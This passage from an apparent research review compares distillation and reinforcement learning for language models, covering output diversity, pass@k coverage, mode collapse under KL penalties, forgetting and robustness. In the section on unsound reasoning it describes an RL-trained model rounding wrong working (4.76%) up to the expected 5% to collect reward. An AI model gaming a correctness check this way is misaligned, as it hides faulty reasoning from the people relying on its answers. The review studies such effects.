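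IFEval is the exception, because the RL-only model became both more accurate and more varied. On Alpaca, the instruction run lost nearly as much diversity as the general run but won only 33% of comparisons with the base model, so diversity can fall without any benefit. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they make it doubtful that RL would have kept 93% of the diversity if it had improved the models as much as trace training did.

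### Coverage at large k

Distillation does better than reinforcement learning in studies that measure diversity by coverage. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, using pass@k for k up to 1,024. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

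Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the RLVR model for 23 of its 25. The same crossover appeared in programming tests, where it is very hard to pass a set of unit tests by guessing.

They also compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one version trained by RLVR and another distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model scored clearly higher than the base model at every value of k. By this measure, distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve, while RLVR narrowed it.

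Lower entropy does not fully explain the RLVR result. Raising the RLVR model's temperature to match the base model's entropy improved coverage slightly but did not close the gap. During one RLVR run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. The model became more reliable on some questions but stopped solving others within that limit.

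In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for these lost questions. They used GRPO, an RLVR algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same question. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the others, so the question has no effect on the update. This happens about 88% of the time for a question that the model solves 4 times in 256, but only 2% of the time for one that it solves 97 times in 256. Most updates therefore come from easier questions, and those updates can lower the chance of solving the hard ones.

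In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, RL greatly raised the success rate on questions that the base model already solved moderately often. But the RL model never solved three of the 18 test questions that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. This is weak evidence of harm, because even without RL, a question with a true success rate of 1 in 256 would go unsolved in 37% of fresh sets of 256 attempts. Overall coverage hardly changed, from 97.2% before RL to 97.0% after it.

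### When the teacher brings nothing new

Distilled students may gain coverage because a strong teacher supplies knowledge that they lacked. Kim and colleagues tested this by training their own student on traces from QwQ-32B, using only questions that the base model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. The student's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%. Its pass@k curve began above the base model's but fell below it as k increased, much as an RLVR model's does.

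A student that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with about 800,000 responses did extend coverage. It solved 21 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 competition (70.0%) within 256 attempts, compared with 17 (56.7%) for the base model. When Kim and colleagues doubled the base model's attempts, it solved no more problems.

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that imitating a stronger model does not automatically extend coverage. They also conclude that distillation extends coverage only when it adds knowledge, but the experiment does not establish this. The two students differed in their teachers and in the difficulty of their questions, and Kim and colleagues' own student was trained on at most 30,000 responses, less than 4% as many as DeepSeek's student. More practice with the same knowledge might also have extended coverage.

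Their self-distillation experiment separates the effect of the training method from the effect of the training responses. They fine-tuned the base model and the RL model on up to eight correct responses per question, taken from one model or the other.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Base, fine-tuned on its own correct responses | 74.7% | 63.4% |
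| RL | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| RL, fine-tuned on its own correct responses | 84.4% | 74.4% |
| Base, fine-tuned on the RL model's correct responses | 80.5% | 74.2% |

Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers barely improved its accuracy on new questions, but fine-tuning it on the RL model's correct answers made it nearly as accurate as the RL model. So fine-tuning can pass on what a model learned through RL, at least as measured by accuracy. The table does not show whether the fine-tuned model's answers are as varied as the RL model's.

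Kim and colleagues infer that RL produced good responses that were absent from the base model's distribution. Yue and colleagues concluded the opposite after finding that a base model assigned high probability to responses from its RL-trained version, though they tested only two problems. Neither result settles the matter. The RL responses might be better for training students because RL selected the clearest solutions among those the base model could already write.

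### Whether longer RL extends coverage

Yue and colleagues left open whether RLVR on a larger scale would overtake the base model. When they increased the number of attempts per question during training from 8 to 32, coverage improved a little but stayed below the base model's at large k. Their controlled runs used only 2,000 mathematics questions, so they are weak evidence about long training on a wide range of problems.

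Liu, Diao and colleagues claimed such an extension in *ProRL* (May 2025), whose subtitle begins "Prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries". *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), which cites *ProRL*, takes the opposite position, with a subtitle saying that RL constrains language models.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that sustained RL training modestly improved a small Qwen model's reasoning, but that learning the expected answer format had a much larger effect. The study isolated 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong with its most likely answer but solved after RL. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. GSM8K is an easy test for such models, though. The base model could already solve 95% of the problems across repeated attempts, which left little room to show that RL extends what it can solve. A convincing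 test needs problems that the base model fails even after many attempts.

### Why reinforcement learning concentrates probability

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) blame mode collapse on the usual training objective. A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as one method that accounts for many of a model's answers. In Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the argument, the objective specifies a target with a single mode by construction.

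The objective rewards good responses and penalises distance from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives the best possible distribution, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives:

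$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two responses $a$ and $b$, dividing one probability by the other removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ratio of two responses' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$, so it stays the same when the rewards are equal. In a made-up example, a starting model uses one correct method five times as often as another.

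| | Starting model | Equal rewards, β = 0.1 | Method 2 scores 0.2 less, β = 0.1 | Method 2 scores 0.2 less, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.10 | 0.833 | 0.973 | 0.99999 |
| Method 2 | 0.02 | 0.167 | 0.026 | 0.00001 |
| Wrong answers | 0.88 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | almost 0 |

When the two methods earn equal rewards, the optimum removes the errors and keeps the ratio between the methods at five to one. The rarer method does not become more common relative to the other, and in this sense *SAGE* (2026) says that RLVR gains stability but loses exploration. If the rewards differ slightly and the penalty is weak, only one method remains.

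Under the formula, a KL penalty leaves every response some probability, which is why *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states that the penalty prevents such a collapse. But in the last column, Method 2 would appear about once in 110,000 responses, so users would almost never see it.

The earlier contrast between the two KL divergences only partly explains why RL narrows a model's outputs. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximising the objective is the same as minimising reverse KL to $\pi^*$, so a model that could match $\pi^*$ exactly would be as varied as $\pi^*$. The same derivation includes a reward for which $\pi^*$ has two modes and RL recovers both. The narrowness comes from the rewards, the starting model and $\beta$, and reverse KL adds to it when the model cannot match $\pi^*$.

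Changing the penalty to forward KL helps only up to a point. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a strategy whose reward exceeds every other's by at least $\Delta$ will take up at least $1-\epsilon$ of the distribution if

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} \ge \frac{1-\nu}{\epsilon}$$

where $\nu$ is its share in the starting model. For a strategy that starts at 20%, a reward advantage of 16β is enough to guarantee it 95%. Under the reverse KL formula above, about 4.3β would do it. In a mathematics experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) nevertheless found that reverse KL performed better. Its authors suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

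### Narrowing without a penalty

Many RLVR runs, including Olmo's, have no KL penalty. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and a KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

A simple case shows how this can happen even when two methods earn the same reward. If training adjusts the logits directly, the gradient for response $a$ is

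$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. In the example, the average is 0.12, so Method 1 gets a push of 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.088 and Method 2 gets 0.02 × 0.88 = 0.018. The common method gains more simply because it is common, and the ratio between the two widens from five to one. Limited sampling makes matters worse. Eight attempts will miss Method 2 altogether 85% of the time.

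Adding a penalty to oppose this pressure does not always preserve coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the lack of a penalty allowed the trace-trained model to recover a little diversity during RL, but they did not run the same stage with one. The theory explains why RL can narrow a model, but it does not yet reliably predict how a given penalty will affect coverage.

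### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

A reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, so two equally good answers seldom tie. By the formula above, RLHF should strongly favour one of them unless the penalty is large. The evidence fits this. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites Kirk et al. (2024) as finding that models trained with RLHF were less diverse than models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also lists low entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models.

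This is consistent with the Olmo result, where fine-tuning caused most of the loss in diversity, because the baselines differ. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with fine-tuning, while the 62% loss is relative to a base model. Fine-tuning can remove most of a base model's variety and RLHF can still remove more. Supervised fine-tuning is also broader than distillation because it includes training on responses written by people, and text by many people usually varies more than text from two related models.

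Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this question for reasoning in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*. Karouzos and colleagues cite them for the finding that supervised fine-tuning raises accuracy with one attempt but lowers pass@k. Yue and colleagues cite the same work for a fall in pass@k after RLVR. Both descriptions could be right if both methods lowered pass@k. The fine-tuning finding is consistent with Kim and colleagues' result for a student that learned no new knowledge. It is also a reason not to generalise from DeepSeek's R1 students, whose teacher was far stronger than they were.

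### Similarity between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues compared models on INFINITY-CHAT, their collection of open-ended requests. The paper is evidence of homogenisation, but it does not identify distillation as the cause. They suggest contamination from synthetic data, which would include both distillation and model-written text that developers collected from the web without meaning to imitate any model. Similar preference training could also make models alike, and comparing finished models cannot separate these explanations.

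Schaeffer and colleagues, who dispute the size of the effect, also re-examined one of the study's leading examples, a request for a metaphor about time. The study had reported that the responses fell into two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed them in several ways, including by what each one compared time to, and none of the analyses supported this. They also found that prompting could reliably raise measured diversity, contrary to the study's conclusion that only changes in training would help. The earlier experiment, which trained two base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, is better evidence that distillation makes models alike.

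### Why the signs differ

Most of the conflict disappears if we treat coverage and the spread of answers as separate quantities. A hypothetical test might have one easy question, one that the base model solves once in 100 attempts, and one that it never solves.

| | Base | After RLVR | After distillation from a strong teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question: success rate | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Easy question: methods among correct answers | two, equally common | two, at 80% and 20% | one |
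| Rarely solved question: success rate | 1% | 0% | 60% |
| Unsolved question: success rate | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Effective number of methods, easy question | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pass@256 on the whole test | 0.64 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The distilled model has the least varied answers to the easy question and the best coverage. Karouzos and colleagues mainly measured variety, and Yue and colleagues measured coverage. Distillation from a strong teacher can add solutions to questions the student could not solve, and also replace the student's several ways of answering easier questions with the teacher's own.

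Karouzos and colleagues compared only final answers, whereas *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) examined the reasoning. It found that RL reduced the variety of incorrect solution paths, while supervised fine-tuning increased the variety of correct ones. A distilled model could therefore explore more routes to an answer and still present the result in the same way each time.

Distillation and RL also differ in how much of a model's behaviour they change. Fine-tuning on 2.3 million traces affects almost everything the student writes. RL on mathematics trains the model on its own attempts, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that this lets it move towards high-reward responses without disturbing older behaviour. That would help to explain why RL-only Olmo models kept practically all of the base model's variety in creative writing, a task they had not been rewarded for.

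The starting point can change how much diversity RL removes, even when the method and the test stay the same. On GSM8K, the RL-only models kept 95% of the base model's diversity on average. In the broad-data line, already fine-tuned and trained with DPO, the RL stage removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%. The mean distance among correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074, so removing errors cannot account for the loss.

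## Robustness after distillation and after reinforcement learning

The main theoretical reason to expect distilled models to be fragile is that they train on their teachers' text but, when generating, must continue from their own text, including any mistakes in it.

### How errors build up

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get for any system that learns by imitating an expert's decisions. Suppose that the student departs from the expert with average probability $\epsilon$ per step, measured in situations that the expert gets into, and that each step costs at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the student's expected cost $J$ satisfies

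$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The cost can grow with the square of the length because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability about $\epsilon$, and it can ruin that step and the $T-t$ steps that follow. Summing over $t$ gives about $\epsilon T^2/2$, which is within the bound.

The table shows a student that departs from its teacher once in a thousand steps.

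| Steps in the response | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected wrong steps if it recovers at once | Expected wrong steps if it never recovers | $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The difference between the two middle columns depends entirely on whether the student can recover from its mistakes, and an error-free teacher gives it no examples of recovery. Reinforcement learning (RL) and on-policy distillation train on the student's own text, which includes what happens after its mistakes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites a 2011 result by Ross and others that learning on-policy can work better than learning from a fixed dataset, even when the same expert guides both.

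The theorem applies only loosely to language models. It assumes that any departure from the expert could be disastrous, but a student that writes "Two" where its teacher would have written "Multiply" has done no harm. Long reasoning traces also contain false starts that the teacher corrects, so a student trained on them sees examples of recovery. But these are recoveries from the teacher's mistakes, and a weaker student will make others. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show whether errors build up in practice.

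### Changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RL, tested what happens when the rules of a task change. It used two tasks and an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions ("north"), and the test allowed only relative ones ("left"). The prompt always stated the current rule.

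Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned checkpoint and used the same amount of compute. The table shows the percentage of games solved, or of correct navigation steps, under the new rule.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown in an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
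| Navigation, with street images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is surprisingly large because both sets of directions include the same commands for going forward and stopping. A model whose only error was to keep outputting "north" at the turns should still have got some steps right.

This is weaker evidence about distillation than the paper's title suggests. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned on what they call expert responses, which for the card game were short answers that gave the cards, their values and a formula in a fixed format. They don't describe a teacher model, and the answers contained no reasoning traces. In every training example with a king, the correct value was 10, so a student could ignore the sentence in the prompt about face cards and still reach a very low loss.

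The RL model also trained under one rule, and its performance didn't collapse, so the lack of variety can't fully explain the SFT model's collapse. During training, the RL model also made several attempts at each problem and received a message from a checking program after each one, while the SFT examples contained one prompt and one answer. The test also allowed several attempts. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of checks in the text version of the card game, RL's gain under the new rule was 0.5 percentage points with one check, 3.0 with five and 6.0 with ten. Much of this gain may have come from learning to use feedback.

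They tried to rule out the data as the cause by fine-tuning on sequences that included failed attempts and the checker's messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself was responsible. However, the extra sequences varied the attempts but not the rule. Testing whether a model can learn to read the rule through SFT would require fine-tuning on examples in which the rule changes.

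*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) is a reply that puts more weight on the data. It studies models that accept images and text, and tries to narrow the gap between SFT and RL by filtering the fine-tuning examples. It also points to evidence that relatively small models can reason better after fine-tuning on distilled responses than after RL. Yet it accepts that SFT usually generalises less well, and mainly disputes the remedy. The same is true of Wu and colleagues' work, in which a reweighted loss improved fine-tuning results without changing the data.

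Chu and colleagues also changed what the models saw while keeping the rules the same. Training on black cards with RL raised the success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while training with SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Training on routes in New York with RL raised the success rate on routes in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test had only 18 routes, so RL raised the number completed from three to 14, and SFT lowered it to two.

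RL failed in every card-game run when applied directly to the base model, because the model's rambling answers gave the checker nothing to score. It also could not fix a navigation model that had already overfitted to the training rule. RL may therefore not restore what a model loses when it is distilled too heavily.

### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested the claim about distillation most directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics questions. Two copies learned from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only traces with correct answers. One learned from traces in the teacher's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, and the other from traces in its ordinary mode. A third copy learned by RL, with a reward for correct answers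 and no teacher.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Base | Thinking traces | Ordinary traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
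| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The student trained on thinking traces did nearly as well as the RL model on these mathematics tests, which makes the differences further down the table easier to interpret. Compared with the base model, the student improved on science and planning but got worse at programming, medicine and all the tasks that need little reasoning. The RL model did better than the base model on every test.

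Some of the low scores probably reflect the form of the student's answers more than its knowledge. HaluEval normally asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so a model that guessed would score about 50%. The student's score of 2.3% suggests that it seldom gave an answer the scorer could read. Answer form may also explain some of the improvements. ACPBench scores rose from 10.7% to more than 65% under all three kinds of training, and mathematics practice seems unlikely to have taught the student that much about planning. A student that can no longer answer in the requested form is less useful, but it would be easier to repair than one that has lost the ability itself.

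The IFEval result is harder to dismiss because IFEval measures whether a model follows the requested form. Both students' scores fell from 69% to about 42%, so lengthy reasoning is not the only cause. The programming result is also evidence against imitation.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a Transferability Index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. Among the more than 20 published models they compare, those trained by RL consistently score higher than those trained by SFT. But the index is erratic. On other reasoning tasks, the student of ordinary traces has an index of 741.5 and the RL model 79.6, even though the RL model did better on three of the four tests. The student's index is inflated because it gained so little in mathematics, and nearly all its relative gain elsewhere came from ACPBench. The published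 models also differ in their data, size and starting point, so the controlled experiment deserves more weight than the survey.

Among the controlled models, the student of ordinary traces also moved further from the base model than the RL model did. Its KL divergence from the base model was 0.283 on IFEval prompts and 0.372 on MATH500, compared with 0.019 and 0.084 for the RL model. For a prompt asking for a resignation email, Huan and colleagues looked for tokens whose rank among the base model's choices had shifted. They found 14 in the RL model's response and 158 in an SFT model's response, where the shifted tokens included "Hmm", "Alternatively" and many instances of "Wait". The counts exaggerate the difference because longer responses give more tokens the chance to shift, but the words show that the student carried its teacher's habits from mathematics into writing an email.

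On tasks that need little reasoning, the RL model scored 53% on average and the student trained on thinking traces scored 21%, although their internal activations shifted by similar amounts (36.9 and 38.2). The size of the shift evidently does not explain the difference in scores.

### Forgetting earlier abilities

The loss on IFEval is a case of forgetting, in which training on a new task damages an ability the model already had. Forgetting is a separate issue from whether a model handles new versions of the task it trained on, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the two issues as complementary.

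In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting after training on a teacher's outputs and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. They started from chat versions of Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and used only the correct responses from the teacher, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) or Countdown (arithmetic puzzles), then tested it on the other two, on MATH and on two safety tests.

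The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points for the two largest students. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Target task | Student | SFT: gain on target | SFT: average loss elsewhere | RL: gain on target | RL: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Llama 8B | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| IFEval | Qwen 7B | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | Llama 8B | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
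| MMLU | Qwen 7B | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Countdown | Llama 8B | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Countdown | Qwen 7B | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Models trained with SFT learned more on IFEval than those trained with RL, and they forgot more in every row of the table. The Llama student forgot more than the Qwen student on all three tasks, even though its teacher was also a Llama model, whose text was probably more familiar to it.

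Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the models' own correct responses, sampled before training began. These models still forgot far more than RL models with a similar gain on the target task, so the teacher was not the only cause of the forgetting. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then failed to reach the same level on the target task, even with more epochs.

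These results seem to conflict with the usual account of the two KL divergences. SFT lowers forward KL, which favours coverage, so it ought to preserve old abilities. Chen and colleagues investigated this with a simulation in which one bell curve stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it forgot slightly less under forward KL. At the same level of success on the new task, its overlap with the old curve fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two curves, as a system with many abilities presumably does in effect, the overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moved the new curve into place and left the old one largely intact.

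In the simulation, the examples for forward KL came only from the new task. Training with forward KL teaches a model to cover whatever is in the training data, and mathematics data, for example, contain nothing that would preserve the model's ability to write letters.

### Does distance from the starting model explain it?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the more a model's responses on a new task diverge from those of the starting model, the more it forgets. They trained dozens of models from a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then compared the best trade-offs SFT and RL achieved between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. As the models improved on the new task, those trained with RL kept nearly all their earlier performance on six unrelated tests, while those trained with SFT lost more, most sharply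 when the new task was mathematics.

To examine the cause, they built a small example that they could train to completion. A network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only on digits, on a new task where it had to answer with any even digit for a picture of an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. Many different ways of answering were therefore correct. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the digits alone, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

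On this account, RL stays close to the original model because it reweights responses the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1, discarding a model's wrong responses and keeping the right ones in their existing proportions gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original. In the earlier example of two methods, the starting model used Method 1 in 10% of its responses and Method 2 in 2%, and the rest were wrong, so discarding the wrong responses would leave the two methods in the same 5 to 1 ratio.

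| Distribution that is always correct | Method 1 | Method 2 | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own correct responses | 0.83 | 0.17 | 2.12 |
| A teacher that uses only Method 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |
| A teacher that uses both equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.41 |
| A teacher that uses only Method 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.91 |

The divergence here is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{starting model})$. In the digit experiment, it predicted forgetting almost as well as the divergence in the other direction, which Shenfeld and colleagues prefer. Copying a teacher moves the student further than necessary unless the teacher uses the same methods in the same proportions as the student. The middle rows show that a more varied teacher is not necessarily closer to the starting model, so a teacher that is good for diversity could be worse for retention.

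If distance is what matters, SFT should do well when its examples are close to the student's own responses. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in the digit experiment, where SFT forgot less than RL when they chose labels to minimise the divergence. They also tested distillation by imitation by fine-tuning a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, and it matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Kim and colleagues found something similar for accuracy when they trained a base model on an RL model's responses.

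One of Chen and colleagues' results does not fit the rule well, however. Models trained on their own correct responses forgot a great deal, even though those responses are the closest possible target according to the proof. Chen and colleagues also report that divergence did not always predict forgetting. One possible explanation is that the proof concerns the full distribution of correct responses, while fine-tuning uses a fixed sample of them. A model that fits the sample too closely ends up far from the distribution the sample came from.

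Regenerating the training responses during fine-tuning seems to limit forgetting. When Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each epoch, fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting and matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on the teacher's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues found that repeatedly sampling from the current model and training only on its correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while a method that used fixed examples and also trained the model to avoid wrong answers behaved like SFT. Both groups attribute the protection to training on the model's current outputs rather than to the penalty for wrong answers. When Chen and colleagues removed RL's usual KL penalty, forgetting stayed about the same except in Llama models trained on IFEval.

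These studies support the forgetting part of the robustness claim better than any other part. But they used models with at most 14 billion parameters and mostly trained them on one narrow task at a time. If a developer distils a general assistant from millions of varied traces, the new data would cover many of the old abilities, so the model might forget much less.

### Perturbed problems and unsound reasoning

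A student that memorised the look of its teacher's solutions should do worse when a problem is reworded or its numbers are changed, but one that learned the method should not. None of the comparisons above tests this on a trace-trained model and an RL-trained model with the same starting point. The card game comes closest because it changes the value of the face cards, but its SFT models did not learn from a teacher's reasoning.

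There is also reason to expect RL to reduce robustness. *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows an answer from a GRPO-trained student whose working led to 4.76%, which it then rounded up to the correct result, 5%. A reward that checks only the final answer gives this full credit, but the same rounding would fail if the numbers were changed so that the correct result was no longer round.

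Zimmer and colleagues therefore used RL but penalised a response if, at any token, the teacher assigned too low a probability to the text so far. They report that this matched the accuracy of plain RL and produced more solutions with sound reasoning. Because a teacher's probabilities reflect its preferences in wording as well as its logic, they compared the score with another model's judgement of whether the reasoning was valid, and found a positive correlation in every run. In this setting, staying closer to the teacher appears to have made the student more reliable, contrary to the original complaint.

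### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. The comparisons of SFT and RL above measure accuracy, not calibration, so they don't show which method harms calibration more.

The training objectives give no strong reason to expect good calibration from either. Imitation makes a student's token probabilities match how often the teacher writes each token. This is a kind of calibration, which Zucchet and Linderman found in OLMo 2, but it concerns the teacher's next token, not whether an answer is true. If a teacher is right 95% of the time and states its answers without hedging, a student that copies the tone but is right only 60% of the time will sound far too confident.

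Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT, and these students copied its authoritative tone without gaining its knowledge. The students' probabilities might have been better calibrated than their prose, but most users see only the prose.

RL with a simple reward for correct answers has a different weakness. It rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and penalizes a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one, so expressing doubt does not increase the model's reward.

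### Adversarial inputs and refusals

Researchers were concerned about how distilled models handle adversarial inputs before the current methods existed. *RoSearch* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested students of BERT, an early language model, that classified film reviews as positive or negative. An attack program replaced words in the reviews until the classifier made a mistake. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.3% to 12.4%, and the accuracy of two students from about 90% to 7.1% and 6.2%.

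The teacher was very fragile, and the students were even less robust. Guo and colleagues suggest that the students' much smaller size may be one of the causes. They raised robustness to more than 45% by searching for better student designs while still using distillation, so distilled students did not have to be fragile. These models chose between two labels and wrote no text, so the percentages are weak evidence about present-day chatbots.

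In the same study, a more robust teacher barely helped the student. Further training on attacked reviews raised BERT's accuracy under attack to 21.3%, but a student of this improved teacher scored only 7.3%, compared with 7.1% for a student of the original. Adding attacked reviews to the student's own training data brought its accuracy to 7.9%. Guo and colleagues recount that earlier work on image classifiers was more successful. Robustness did pass from teacher to student, though how much varied with the teacher and the dataset. More of it passed on when the student learned to predict for an altered image what its teacher predicted for the original.

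Language-model students can learn safe behaviour in a similar way if the teacher's text contains it, as students trained on ChatGPT's outputs did. Mathematics traces contain no refusals, so training on them can only preserve a student's existing ability to refuse or damage it, which would be another case of forgetting.

Chen and colleagues' average losses include two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but an average does not show whether a student became more willing to help with harmful requests or worse at mathematics. Neither Shenfeld and colleagues' six tests of earlier abilities nor Huan and colleagues' 12 tests include refusals. A comparison that isolates safety would give the same harmful prompts to a trace-trained model and an RL-trained model from the same starting point. It would also count refusals of harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything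 would get a perfect score.

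## How to set up an experiment that measures the trade-off

None of the comparisons above measured imitation, diversity and robustness together in models that shared a starting point and reached the same accuracy. A research team could do this by extending the best-known comparison of distillation with RL to add the measurements and controls it lacks.

### DeepSeek's comparison on one 32B base model

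In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, by RL on mathematics, code and science questions, and another by SFT on 800,000 responses generated with R1.

| Test (accuracy, %) | RL | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
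| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

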